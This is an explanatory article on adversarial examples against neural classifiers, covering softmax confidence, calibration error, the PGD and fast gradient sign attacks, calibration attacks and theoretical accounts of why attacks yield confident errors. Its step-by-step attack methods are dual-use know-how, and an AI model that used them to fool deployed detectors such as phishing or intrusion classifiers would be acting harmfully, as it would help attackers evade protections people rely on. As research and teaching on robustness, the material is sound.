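# High-confidence errors and low-confidence outputs of neural classifiers under adversarial inputs

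## What confidence is and how an attack can distort it

A neural classifier is a network that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a web page, to one class from a fixed list. It also attaches a probability to its answer, and people who build systems around the classifier rely on that probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give two examples in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle-detection network is unsure, and a hospital should pass a diagnosis to a doctor when the network's confidence is low.

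An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier fail on it. Researchers demonstrated such inputs against simple spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an efficient way to construct them for neural networks, according to the 2025 taxonomy of attacks by NIST, the US standards institute.

The failure can take two forms. In a confident error, the network predicts a wrong class with confidence above a stated threshold, such as 90%. In confidence suppression, the attack lowers the confidence of a prediction, whether or not the predicted class changes. A system that accepts high-confidence predictions will accept a confident error, while suppression can leave a doctor with many cases to review that the network had classified correctly. Researchers disagree about which form is more common. Some hold that confident error is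 the normal result of how these networks work, some that unfamiliar inputs usually lower confidence, and some that the outcome depends on the attacker's goal and how much the attacker may change the input. Part of the disagreement is about how to define the terms.

### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. Take a network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and foxes, and a picture of a cat that yields logits of 4, 1 and 0. A function called softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

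probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + …)

The three exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Confidence is the largest of these, 93.6%. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 104, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities.

The margin is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit, here 4 − 1 = 3. If an attacker alters the picture so that the logits become 1, 4 and 0, the margin is −3 and the network labels the cat a dog with the same 93.6% confidence as before. If the logits instead become 2, 1.9 and 0, the label is still "cat" but the confidence drops to 49%.

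Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The loss is 0.07 for the original picture, 0.71 for the one at 49% and 3.07 for the cat labelled a dog. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss over the training data. Since a softmax probability never quite reaches 1, the loss never quite reaches zero. Guo and colleagues point out that higher confidence therefore still reduces the loss after a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly.

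With two classes, the margin m alone determines the probability of the true class, which is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). A margin of 0 gives 50%, 2.2 gives 90% and 4.6 gives 99%. A margin of −2.2 means 90% confidence in the wrong class.

With more classes, these figures become upper limits, because the additional classes also receive some of the probability. With 1,000 classes, a class whose logit is 4.6 above every other has a probability of only about 9%, and it needs a lead of about 9.1 to reach 90%. A strongly negative margin also does not prove that an error is confident, because the margin compares the predicted class only with the true class, and another wrong class may have a logit close to that of the predicted class.

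### How low confidence can go

Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so with K classes the highest probability is at least 1/K. This minimum is 50% for two classes, 10% for ten and 0.1% for a thousand. At the boundary between two predicted classes, the top two probabilities are equal, so each is at most 50%. An attack that moves an input gradually across the boundary must therefore pass through a point where confidence is 50% or less, however high the confidence is on the other side.

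Some networks replace softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns each logit z into a probability independently of the others. A sigmoid network can therefore assign a low probability to every class at once. For example, if the logits for cat, dog and fox are all −5, each class gets a probability of one third under softmax but 0.7% under sigmoids.

A classifier can give every class a low probability, but training doesn't ensure that it will do so for meaningless inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted any class probability above 50% as an error. With a softmax output layer, the error rate was 98.35%, and the average confidence on the errors was 92.8%. With a separate sigmoid for each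 class, the error rate fell to 68% and the average confidence on the errors to 87.9%.

### Budgets, access and aims

An attack needs a limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. A budget is meaningful only with its norm, because the same change can have a different size in each. If an attacker changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change measures 0.25 in L∞, 7 in L2 and 784 in L0.

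Goodfellow and colleagues justify small L∞ budgets by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond differently to a change smaller than that. On MNIST they allow a budget of 0.25, because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after such a change.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Some black-box attackers receive confidence scores with each answer, so they can track whether confidence rises or falls from query to query. Others see only the predicted label, which tells them only whether the class has changed. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the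 wrong class in advance and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), reverses training by keeping the weights fixed and changing the input to raise the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write the attacker's goal as maximizing L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ, where L is the loss, θ the weights, x the input, y its true class and δ the perturbation. The L∞ version works as follows.

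1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project the result. Any pixel that has left the budget goes back to the budget's edge.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising or a set number of steps is over.

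*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the rule for one round as x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y))], where Π is the projection. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. In *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019), the projection also keeps each pixel within the range of valid values. With a budget of 0.03, for example, a pixel starting at 0.40 stays between 0.37 and 0.43, and a pixel starting at 0.99 cannot exceed 1. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε instead of many small ones.

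To test how thoroughly PGD searches, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better, but acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss may exist. If PGD fails to produce a confident error, that is evidence that none lies within the budget, but it does not prove it.

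PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the true class and so does not determine the model's confidence in its prediction. The loss has no upper limit, so the attack keeps lowering the true class's probability after the predicted class has changed. With ten classes, a true-class probability of 0.1% could leave 99.9% on one wrong class or 11.1% on each of the nine wrong classes. A targeted attack removes this ambiguity by lowering the loss for a chosen wrong class, which raises that class's probability.

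Some attacks target confidence itself. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) defines two of them. The underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up, while the overconfidence attack pushes the predicted class's probability toward 1. Both discard any step that would change the predicted label.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, 80 are right. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

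ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a network makes 60 predictions at 95% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 at 65%, of which 26 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 points and 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the predictions, so it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 points.

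In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was far more confident than accurate, while an old 5-layer network was well calibrated. The trend toward overconfidence that many people inferred from this result did not last. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that the most recent image models at the time were among the best calibrated, particularly those without convolutions (layers that apply the same small filter across the whole image).

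Good calibration on ordinary data does not protect against an attack, however, because ECE is an average over whatever inputs are measured. Obadinma and colleagues work out the worst case for an attacker who changes confidence but no predicted labels. If all wrong predictions have 100% confidence and all correct ones have the minimum, 1/K, the ECE reaches 1 − q/K, where K is the number of classes and q is the accuracy. For a ten-class network, this means the ECE could reach 0.91 while accuracy stays at 90%.

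### The possible outcomes

The table sorts attack results by what happens to the predicted class, the final confidence and the starting point. "High" means above the chosen threshold, and the low-confidence rows assume that confidence was high before the attack.

| Result of the attack | From a real input, correctly classified at first | From noise, which has no right class |
|---|---|---|
| Class kept, confidence high | No error | Confident error (fooling image) |
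| Class kept, confidence low | Confidence suppression | Confidence suppression, but harmless |
| Class changed, confidence high | Confident error | Confident error (fooling image) |
| Class changed, confidence low | Confidence suppression, with a wrong answer | Confidence suppression, but harmless |

A fooling image is meaningless to people, but a classifier assigns it to a class with high confidence. Every class is wrong for noise, so the output is an error whether or not the label changes, and the classifier should ideally have low confidence. Real inputs that the network already misclassified are a separate case, because an overconfidence attack on one of them produces a confident error without changing the label.

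The bottom left cell causes a lot of confusion. In any study that reports only error rates, a cat labelled a dog at 40% confidence counts as a successful attack, even though the error is low-confidence.

### Three meanings of "more common"

A claim that one outcome is more common may refer to the share of all possible inputs. For images, such a claim is mostly about noise, because almost all possible images are noise. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude from their test that networks of this type almost always mishandle a randomly chosen input. But another way of drawing the random inputs could give a different figure. They drew each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and about two thirds of such values lie outside the range from 0 to 1 that they used for MNIST pixels elsewhere in the paper.

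The claim may instead refer to the share of inputs that a stated attack finds. An attack searches for inputs that meet its objective rather than sampling the space evenly. The underconfidence attack of Obadinma and colleagues can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, whereas a targeted attack with a large budget searches for confident errors even if they are rare among the inputs within reach. The share therefore depends on the attack, the budget and the norm as well as the network.

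Evidence about attacks in real use is thin. NIST reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures, but this count does not include confidence scores. In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients.

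That finding comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, in which Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues also studied a commercial detector of phishing pages. They identified 100 adversarial pages, which attackers had made using simple methods. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces their counts, including 20 pages with cropping and 13 with no visible logo, and cautions that only the attacker could confirm the tactic behind a page. The sample's selection bias matters more here. According to NIST, the 100 pages came from 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain and sent to human analysts, so the sample could not include a phishing page that the detector had passed as harmless with 99% confidence.

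## The view that confident errors are the normal result

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that a network trained by gradient descent will normally be confident when an attacker fools it. Networks that are easy to train respond almost linearly to their inputs, so a change that pushes the scores toward a wrong class keeps pushing them at about the same rate after the prediction has changed. The network can end up as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one. Later work strengthened this argument by showing that training keeps enlarging the logits after a network has learned its examples, which makes its errors more confident, and that in some settings training provably produces networks that small input changes can fool.

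### How small changes add up

In a linear classifier with two classes, the margin is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x + b, with one weight per pixel. If an attacker adds a perturbation η to the picture, the margin changes by w·η. With an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker does the most damage by lowering every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and raising every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Every change then lowers the margin and none cancels another:

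fall in margin = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The budget does not depend on the number of pixels in the picture, but the margin falls further as that number grows.

Suppose a hypothetical classifier has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. An adversarial change of ε = 0.25 to each pixel lowers the margin by only 0.0125 per pixel, but by 9.8 in total. An image that starts with a margin of 4, or 98.2% confidence in the right class, ends with a margin of −5.8, or 99.7% confidence in the wrong one.

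Random noise of the same size moves the margin far less. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the margin typically moves by about 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35. The deliberate change moves it 28 times as far, and 28 is the square root of the number of pixels. A classifier can therefore work well on noisy pictures and still fail on deliberately altered ones.

The margin falls at a constant rate as the budget grows. In this example it reaches zero at ε = 0.10, where confidence is 50%. The classifier's confidence in the wrong class is 90% at ε = 0.16 and 99% at ε = 0.22. An attacker who uses a full budget of 0.25 therefore pushes the input past the range where confidence is low.

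However, the result depends on the rules of the attack. Suppose every pixel starts at exactly 0 or 1 and the attacker must keep it within that range, so black pixels cannot be made darker or white ones lighter. If this blocks half of the changes, the margin falls by 4.9 rather than 9.8, to −0.9. The classifier is still wrong, but with only 71% confidence.

### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers keep them nearly linear so that they are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid units usually operate in the middle of their curve, where it is almost straight.

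If a network is nearly linear around a given picture, the attack on a linear classifier should work on it too. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the weights, and the attacker adds

η = ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

with the same symbols as in projected gradient descent. This is the fast gradient sign method. Because it takes a single step, it needs only one gradient, which a computer obtains by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses. For logistic regression, the linear two-class classifier with a sigmoid output, the method is exact and no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a logistic regression model that distinguished threes from sevens in MNIST. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, gave to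 a photograph, using an ε of 0.007. That is the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested directly whether a deep network responds linearly. It moved one image of a four by varying amounts ε along the direction of the attack and recorded the ten logits of a maxout network. The logits followed nearly straight segments as ε changed. The wrong predictions held over a wide range of ε and became extreme as ε grew.

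Goodfellow and colleagues traced a line through the input space and found that its direction mattered much more than the exact distance along it. This was evidence against the suggestion, made by the researchers who first reported adversarial examples in deep networks, that such examples sit in tiny pockets scattered through the input space, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers. If they did, an attacker would have to hit a precise spot.

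### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues measured both error and confidence under the fast gradient sign method, for networks that had received ordinary training.

| Network | Data | ε | Error rate | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

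The budgets in the table are not comparable across datasets, because the MNIST pixels ranged from 0 to 1, while the preprocessed CIFAR-10 values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

The mean confidence of a network's errors can set a minimum on the share of errors above a given threshold, though it does not determine the exact share. The maxout network's errors on MNIST had a mean confidence of 97.6%. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, they fell short of 100% by 2.4 points on average, so at most 24% of them could have fallen short by 10 points or more. At least 76% must therefore have had confidence above 90%. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 66% for the CIFAR-10 network. It gives no useful minimum for the shallow softmax classifier, because a mean of 79.3% is possible even if no error has confidence above 90%.

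The shallow classifier, the most linear of the three, had the highest error rate but the lowest confidence. Linearity therefore explains the attack's success better than it explains the network's confidence afterwards, which also depends on the size of the weights.

The control experiments support the idea that direction is what matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on pictures with every pixel randomly moved up or down by ε. The attack still caused an error rate of 86.2%, with a mean confidence of 97.3%. When they instead drew the noise uniformly from between −ε and ε, the figures were 90.4% and 97.8%. As in the worked example, random noise has almost no effect along the direction of the weights, so training on it teaches a network little about the attack.

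Combining networks did not help much either. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted a single member. Only the radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near stored points, had low confidence on the adversarial inputs it misclassified.

Separate networks also tended to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues altered pictures to fool a deep maxout network, then gave them to a shallow softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The researchers propose that different networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier trained on that data. They acknowledge that this does not account for all the shared errors.

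### Why training keeps raising confidence

Training data are called separable if a linear classifier can label every example correctly. Doubling all the weights of a classifier that does so doubles every margin and lowers the cross-entropy loss on every example. The weights can always be doubled again, so no finite set of weights minimizes the loss.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in this situation. After t steps, the weights are approximately

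w(t) ≈ ŵ × log t

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The reason is that the loss on a well-classified example is about e^(−margin), so the examples with the smallest margins soon account for almost all of the gradient. Gradient descent keeps adding those examples to the weights, and the weights turn toward the direction that separates them best. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes late training in the same way: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has the optimizer lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it.

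The growth is slow but has no limit. The closest training examples have a margin of about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million, ignoring a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. Doubling the margin requires squaring the number of steps.

This growth also makes wrong answers more confident. If a new picture falls on the wrong side of the boundary, larger weights make its margin more negative. Soudry and colleagues prove that if the maximum-margin solution misclassifies even one example in a validation set (examples kept out of training), the loss on that set must eventually grow in proportion to log t.

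They observed the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization (a penalty on large weights). Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the size of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The network made fewer mistakes, but their average loss was higher. If the misclassified pictures account for nearly all of the final loss, each has an average loss of about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the true class.

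Larger logits make a network's errors more confident without making it easier to fool. In the worked example, doubling every weight raises the original margin from 4 to 8 and the fall from 9.8 to 19.6. The attacker still needs a budget of 0.10 to reach the boundary, because whether an attack succeeds depends on the direction of the weights, not their size. But with the full budget of 0.25, the final margin is −11.6 instead of −5.8, and confidence in the wrong class rises from 99.7% to 99.999%. With weights a quarter of their original size, that confidence would be 81%.

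*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to many deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L, where L is a fixed number. ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to each unit's sum) have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, the size of the weights grows as (log t)^(1/L). The output scales with the L-th power of that size, so the logits again grow roughly as log t.

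The proofs leave out several features of ordinary practice. They assume that the network eventually classifies all its training data correctly and that nothing penalizes large weights. With such a penalty, the weights eventually stop growing. Soudry and colleagues also found that Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, did not converge to the same solution on a simple dataset. The size of the steps seems to matter less. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (2023) proves that logistic regression moves toward the maximum-margin direction even with large steps. Whether complex modern models behave similarly is still an empirical question. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to do machine learning research, treats continued margin growth as a trend to look for in such models by tracking the margin after the training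 error reaches zero.

Calibration studies give the theory mixed support. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that networks were overconfident, as one would expect if logits keep growing. But Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that newer image models were better calibrated, so the growth of logits doesn't determine how confident a finished network is, even on ordinary data.

### Why training can leave a network easy to fool

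Large logits produce confident errors only if an attacker can push an input across the decision boundary. In a linear classifier, the preference for large margins makes this harder, because the maximum-margin boundary lies as far as possible, in L2 distance, from the nearest training example. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that the same preference does not guarantee a distant boundary in two-layer ReLU networks.

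They illustrate the problem with a simple dataset. There are d training examples in d dimensions, all of length √d and all at right angles to one another. Half belong to class +1 and half to class −1, and the sign of the network's output gives the predicted class. Both of the following networks give every example the correct output, +1 or −1:

- In the robust network, each unit responds to one example only. A negative bias keeps it switched off for all the others. To change a prediction, an attacker needs an L2 perturbation of at least √d/2.
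- In the fragile network, the units point in the same directions, but their weights are half as large and they have no biases. Each example sits exactly at the point where all the other units are about to switch on. A perturbation of length 2√2, or about 2.8, switches on every unit of the opposite class slightly, and together they turn an output of +1 into −1.

With d = 784, the robust network withstands perturbations of up to 14, while a perturbation of 2.8 is enough to reverse the fragile network's output. Yet gradient descent favors the fragile network because it produces the same outputs with smaller weights. The attack on the fragile network adds up many small effects, as an attack on a linear classifier does.

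The general theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers networks of any width trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The training examples must be nearly at right angles to one another, and their number is limited, to 261 if they are exactly at right angles in 784 dimensions. Training then converges in direction to a network whose output on every training example is exactly +1 or −1, up to a common scale. A single small perturbation, added to the examples of one class and subtracted from those of the other, turns every +1 into −1 or lower and every −1 into +1 or higher. Gradient flow converges to this network even though another exists that would withstand much larger perturbations.

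By this theorem, the wrong output is at least as large as the right one was, so the network's confidence in the wrong class is at least as high as its confidence in the right class had been. Both confidences approach 100% during training because the common scale keeps growing.

The experiments used more examples than the theorem allows. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random data with dimension d from 100 to 1,000, using as many as d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 when d was 1,000. They searched for one perturbation that would reverse the prediction on every example whose margin was within 10% of the smallest, a group that included at least 92% of the examples. The perturbation they needed was far shorter than √d. Widening the network from 100 units to 8,000 made almost no difference.

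That theorem covers only examples from the training set. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) covers new examples too, for data that fall into clusters, each with its own class. It proves that training leads to a network that classifies new examples well, but that one small perturbation can fool the network on almost all of them. In d dimensions, with about √d clusters in random directions, the perturbation has a length of about d^(1/4), whereas a robust network would withstand about √d. For d = 10,000, these lengths are 10 and 100, ignoring constant factors. The same perturbation also works on every network that training could converge to, which fits the common observation that adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. However, the theorem guarantees only that the predicted class changes and puts no lower limit on the confidence of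 the error.

Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for much longer than usual and found that this noticeably increased the L2 perturbation needed to fool them, on both training and test images. This finding is compatible with the theorems of Vardi and colleagues, which compare the final network with the best one possible rather than with an earlier version of itself. The theorems therefore do not show that every additional step of training makes a network easier to fool.

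### Perturbations as real evidence

Another argument for confident error draws on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which proposes that a perturbation fools a network because it contains genuine evidence for the wrong class, in patterns in the data that people do not notice.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, adjusted to have an average of zero. With classes y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the class. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker changes each input, within the allowed budget, to minimize y × f(x). Otherwise it is non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, because both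 lower the loss.

In the worked example, suppose that a pixel with a positive weight has an average brightness of 0.6 in one class and 0.4 in the other. Each pixel then helps to distinguish the classes, and 784 of them give an average margin of about 4. An attacker who lowers the pixel by 0.25 takes it from 0.6 to 0.35, below the other class's average of 0.4. The altered picture then contains more evidence for the wrong class than a typical picture of that class does, so the classifier goes from 98.2% confidence in the right answer to 99.7% confidence in the wrong one.

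To find out whether real perturbations contain such evidence, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong.

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat", at random.
2. Alter the picture slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set and train a new network on the result.
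5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The new network reached good accuracy on the ordinary test set. It recognized real cats even though it was trained on pictures that looked like dogs and were labeled "cat". Because the target classes were random, the network could not have learned this from the visible content of the pictures, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. The researchers also used a robust network to filter such patterns out of the training data, and ordinary training on the filtered pictures produced a network with considerable resistance to attack.

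On this account, a network that is confident about an altered picture is responding correctly to patterns that usually predict the class. However, the experiments measured accuracy, not confidence, so they explain why a network might be sure of a wrong answer but don't show how often this happens. The account is also incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples, constructed by Nakkiran, from which a new network could not learn anything useful. They conclude that fragile but useful features are enough to make a network vulnerable, even if there are other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart.

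### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016) give the most detailed criticism in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They accept that the effect of a perturbation grows with the number of pixels, but point out that the original score grows too. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ratio between the two stays constant. To test this, they enlarged MNIST threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Raising the error rate to 99% took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger pictures were no easier to attack.

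This is a good objection to the claim that high dimension alone makes a classifier vulnerable, but it relies on interpolation, which gives the added pixels as much information about the class as the old ones had. In other data, additional inputs may carry little information about the class and still give an attacker more to change. The objection also doesn't affect the prediction about confidence. If the score and the effect of the perturbation both grow 51-fold, as they would in the worked example at 200 × 200 pixels with the same weights, the attack moves the margin from 204 to about −296. It needs the same ε as before, but the error is far more extreme.

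Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In their pictures, the left half is random noise, and the right half is completely black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the entire right half grey, and anyone would then agree that the picture lies between the classes. Linear behaviour is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. The classifier must also rely on inputs that each carry less evidence than the attacker's permitted change can reverse. In the worked example, an average MNIST-like pixel carries 0.1 and the attacker can change it by 0.25, while each pixel in the right half of these pictures carries 0.5. The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues meet this condition,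 because a permitted change can reverse them.

Tanay and Griffin's third objection is that attacks on linear and deep models look different. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble an average three minus an average seven. Those that fooled GoogLeNet were invisible and looked like random noise. An explanation of the first kind may therefore not apply to the second.

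Their alternative explanation is boundary tilting. Real pictures occupy only a thin region of the space of all possible pictures, and the boundary between two classes extends beyond that region. The boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data without misclassifying any of it. Suppose a classifier receives two measurements. The first is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second is always close to 0. With weights of 1 and 0, an attacker must change the first measurement by 1 to reach the boundary. With weights of 1 and 10, the classifier gives almost the same scores on real data, but changing the second measurement by 0.1 is enough to reach the boundary, and changing it by 0.2 turns a score of +1 into −1.

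Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and those of a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose average is closer. In this example the angle is 84 degrees. They found that strong regularization kept the angle small, while weak regularization let the classifier overfit by tilting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later described deep networks in the same way, with boundaries tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary.

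Boundary tilting is a different account of why the boundary is close, but it also leads to confident errors. Tanay and Griffin call an input the mirror image of another if the classifier assigns it to the other class with the same confidence. For a linear classifier, reaching the mirror image takes exactly twice the perturbation needed to reach the boundary. An attacker who can cross the boundary with half the budget can therefore produce an error as confident as the original correct answer.

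Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, argue that overconfident models are more likely to be vulnerable, and that the underlying cause is the use of large networks with too little regularization. Of their logistic regression models for distinguishing threes from sevens, the most accurate on ordinary digits was the easiest to attack. Confidence by itself cannot cause vulnerability, because multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by a constant greater than one raises its confidence without changing any prediction. The two could still occur together if weak regularization lets the weights grow and the decision boundary tilt.

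Goodfellow and colleagues had found regularization of little use. They tried penalizing the absolute size of the weights in the first layer of a maxout network. With a coefficient of 0.0025, the network could not get below 5% error on its training data, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. They also argued that overfitting should produce different mistakes in different networks, whereas the networks they tested often agreed on the wrong class. Galloway and colleagues reply that networks trained on the same data with the same procedure can overfit in the same way.

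*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes a rival explanation, that adversarial examples arise mainly from networks' inherent uncertainty about their predictions. If that were the main cause, confidence should stay low after the predicted class changes. The mean confidences of 96.6% and 97.6% in the 2014 experiments are hard to reconcile with this at the budgets used. They are weaker evidence about attacks that stop just past the boundary, where even the linear classifier in the worked example has a confidence barely above 50%.

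## The view that unfamiliar inputs usually lower confidence

Neural classifiers are usually less confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. Most unfamiliar inputs arrive by accident, as when a digit classifier receives a letter or a classifier of film reviews receives a product review. One explanation for the lower confidence is that an unfamiliar input produces only a weak signal inside the network, so the output falls back toward a default guess. In the main experiments on this effect, however, adversarial inputs made with the fast gradient sign method raised confidence, rather than lowering it as other unfamiliar inputs usually do.

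### Confidence on naturally unfamiliar data

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether softmax confidence alone could separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input has higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A value of 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives some of their results.

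| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Mean confidence on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST | Other handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | Printed letters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Film reviews (2 classes) | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |

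A network can be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones and still be far too confident. The MNIST network averaged 91% confidence on random noise, though it was more confident on a real digit than on a noise image nine times out of ten. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high values to the exponential in softmax, because a small rise in one logit can change the probabilities a lot. They also found that confidence falls less when the new data resemble the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text averaged 81% confidence on tweets but 93% on weblogs, which are closer to newspapers in style.

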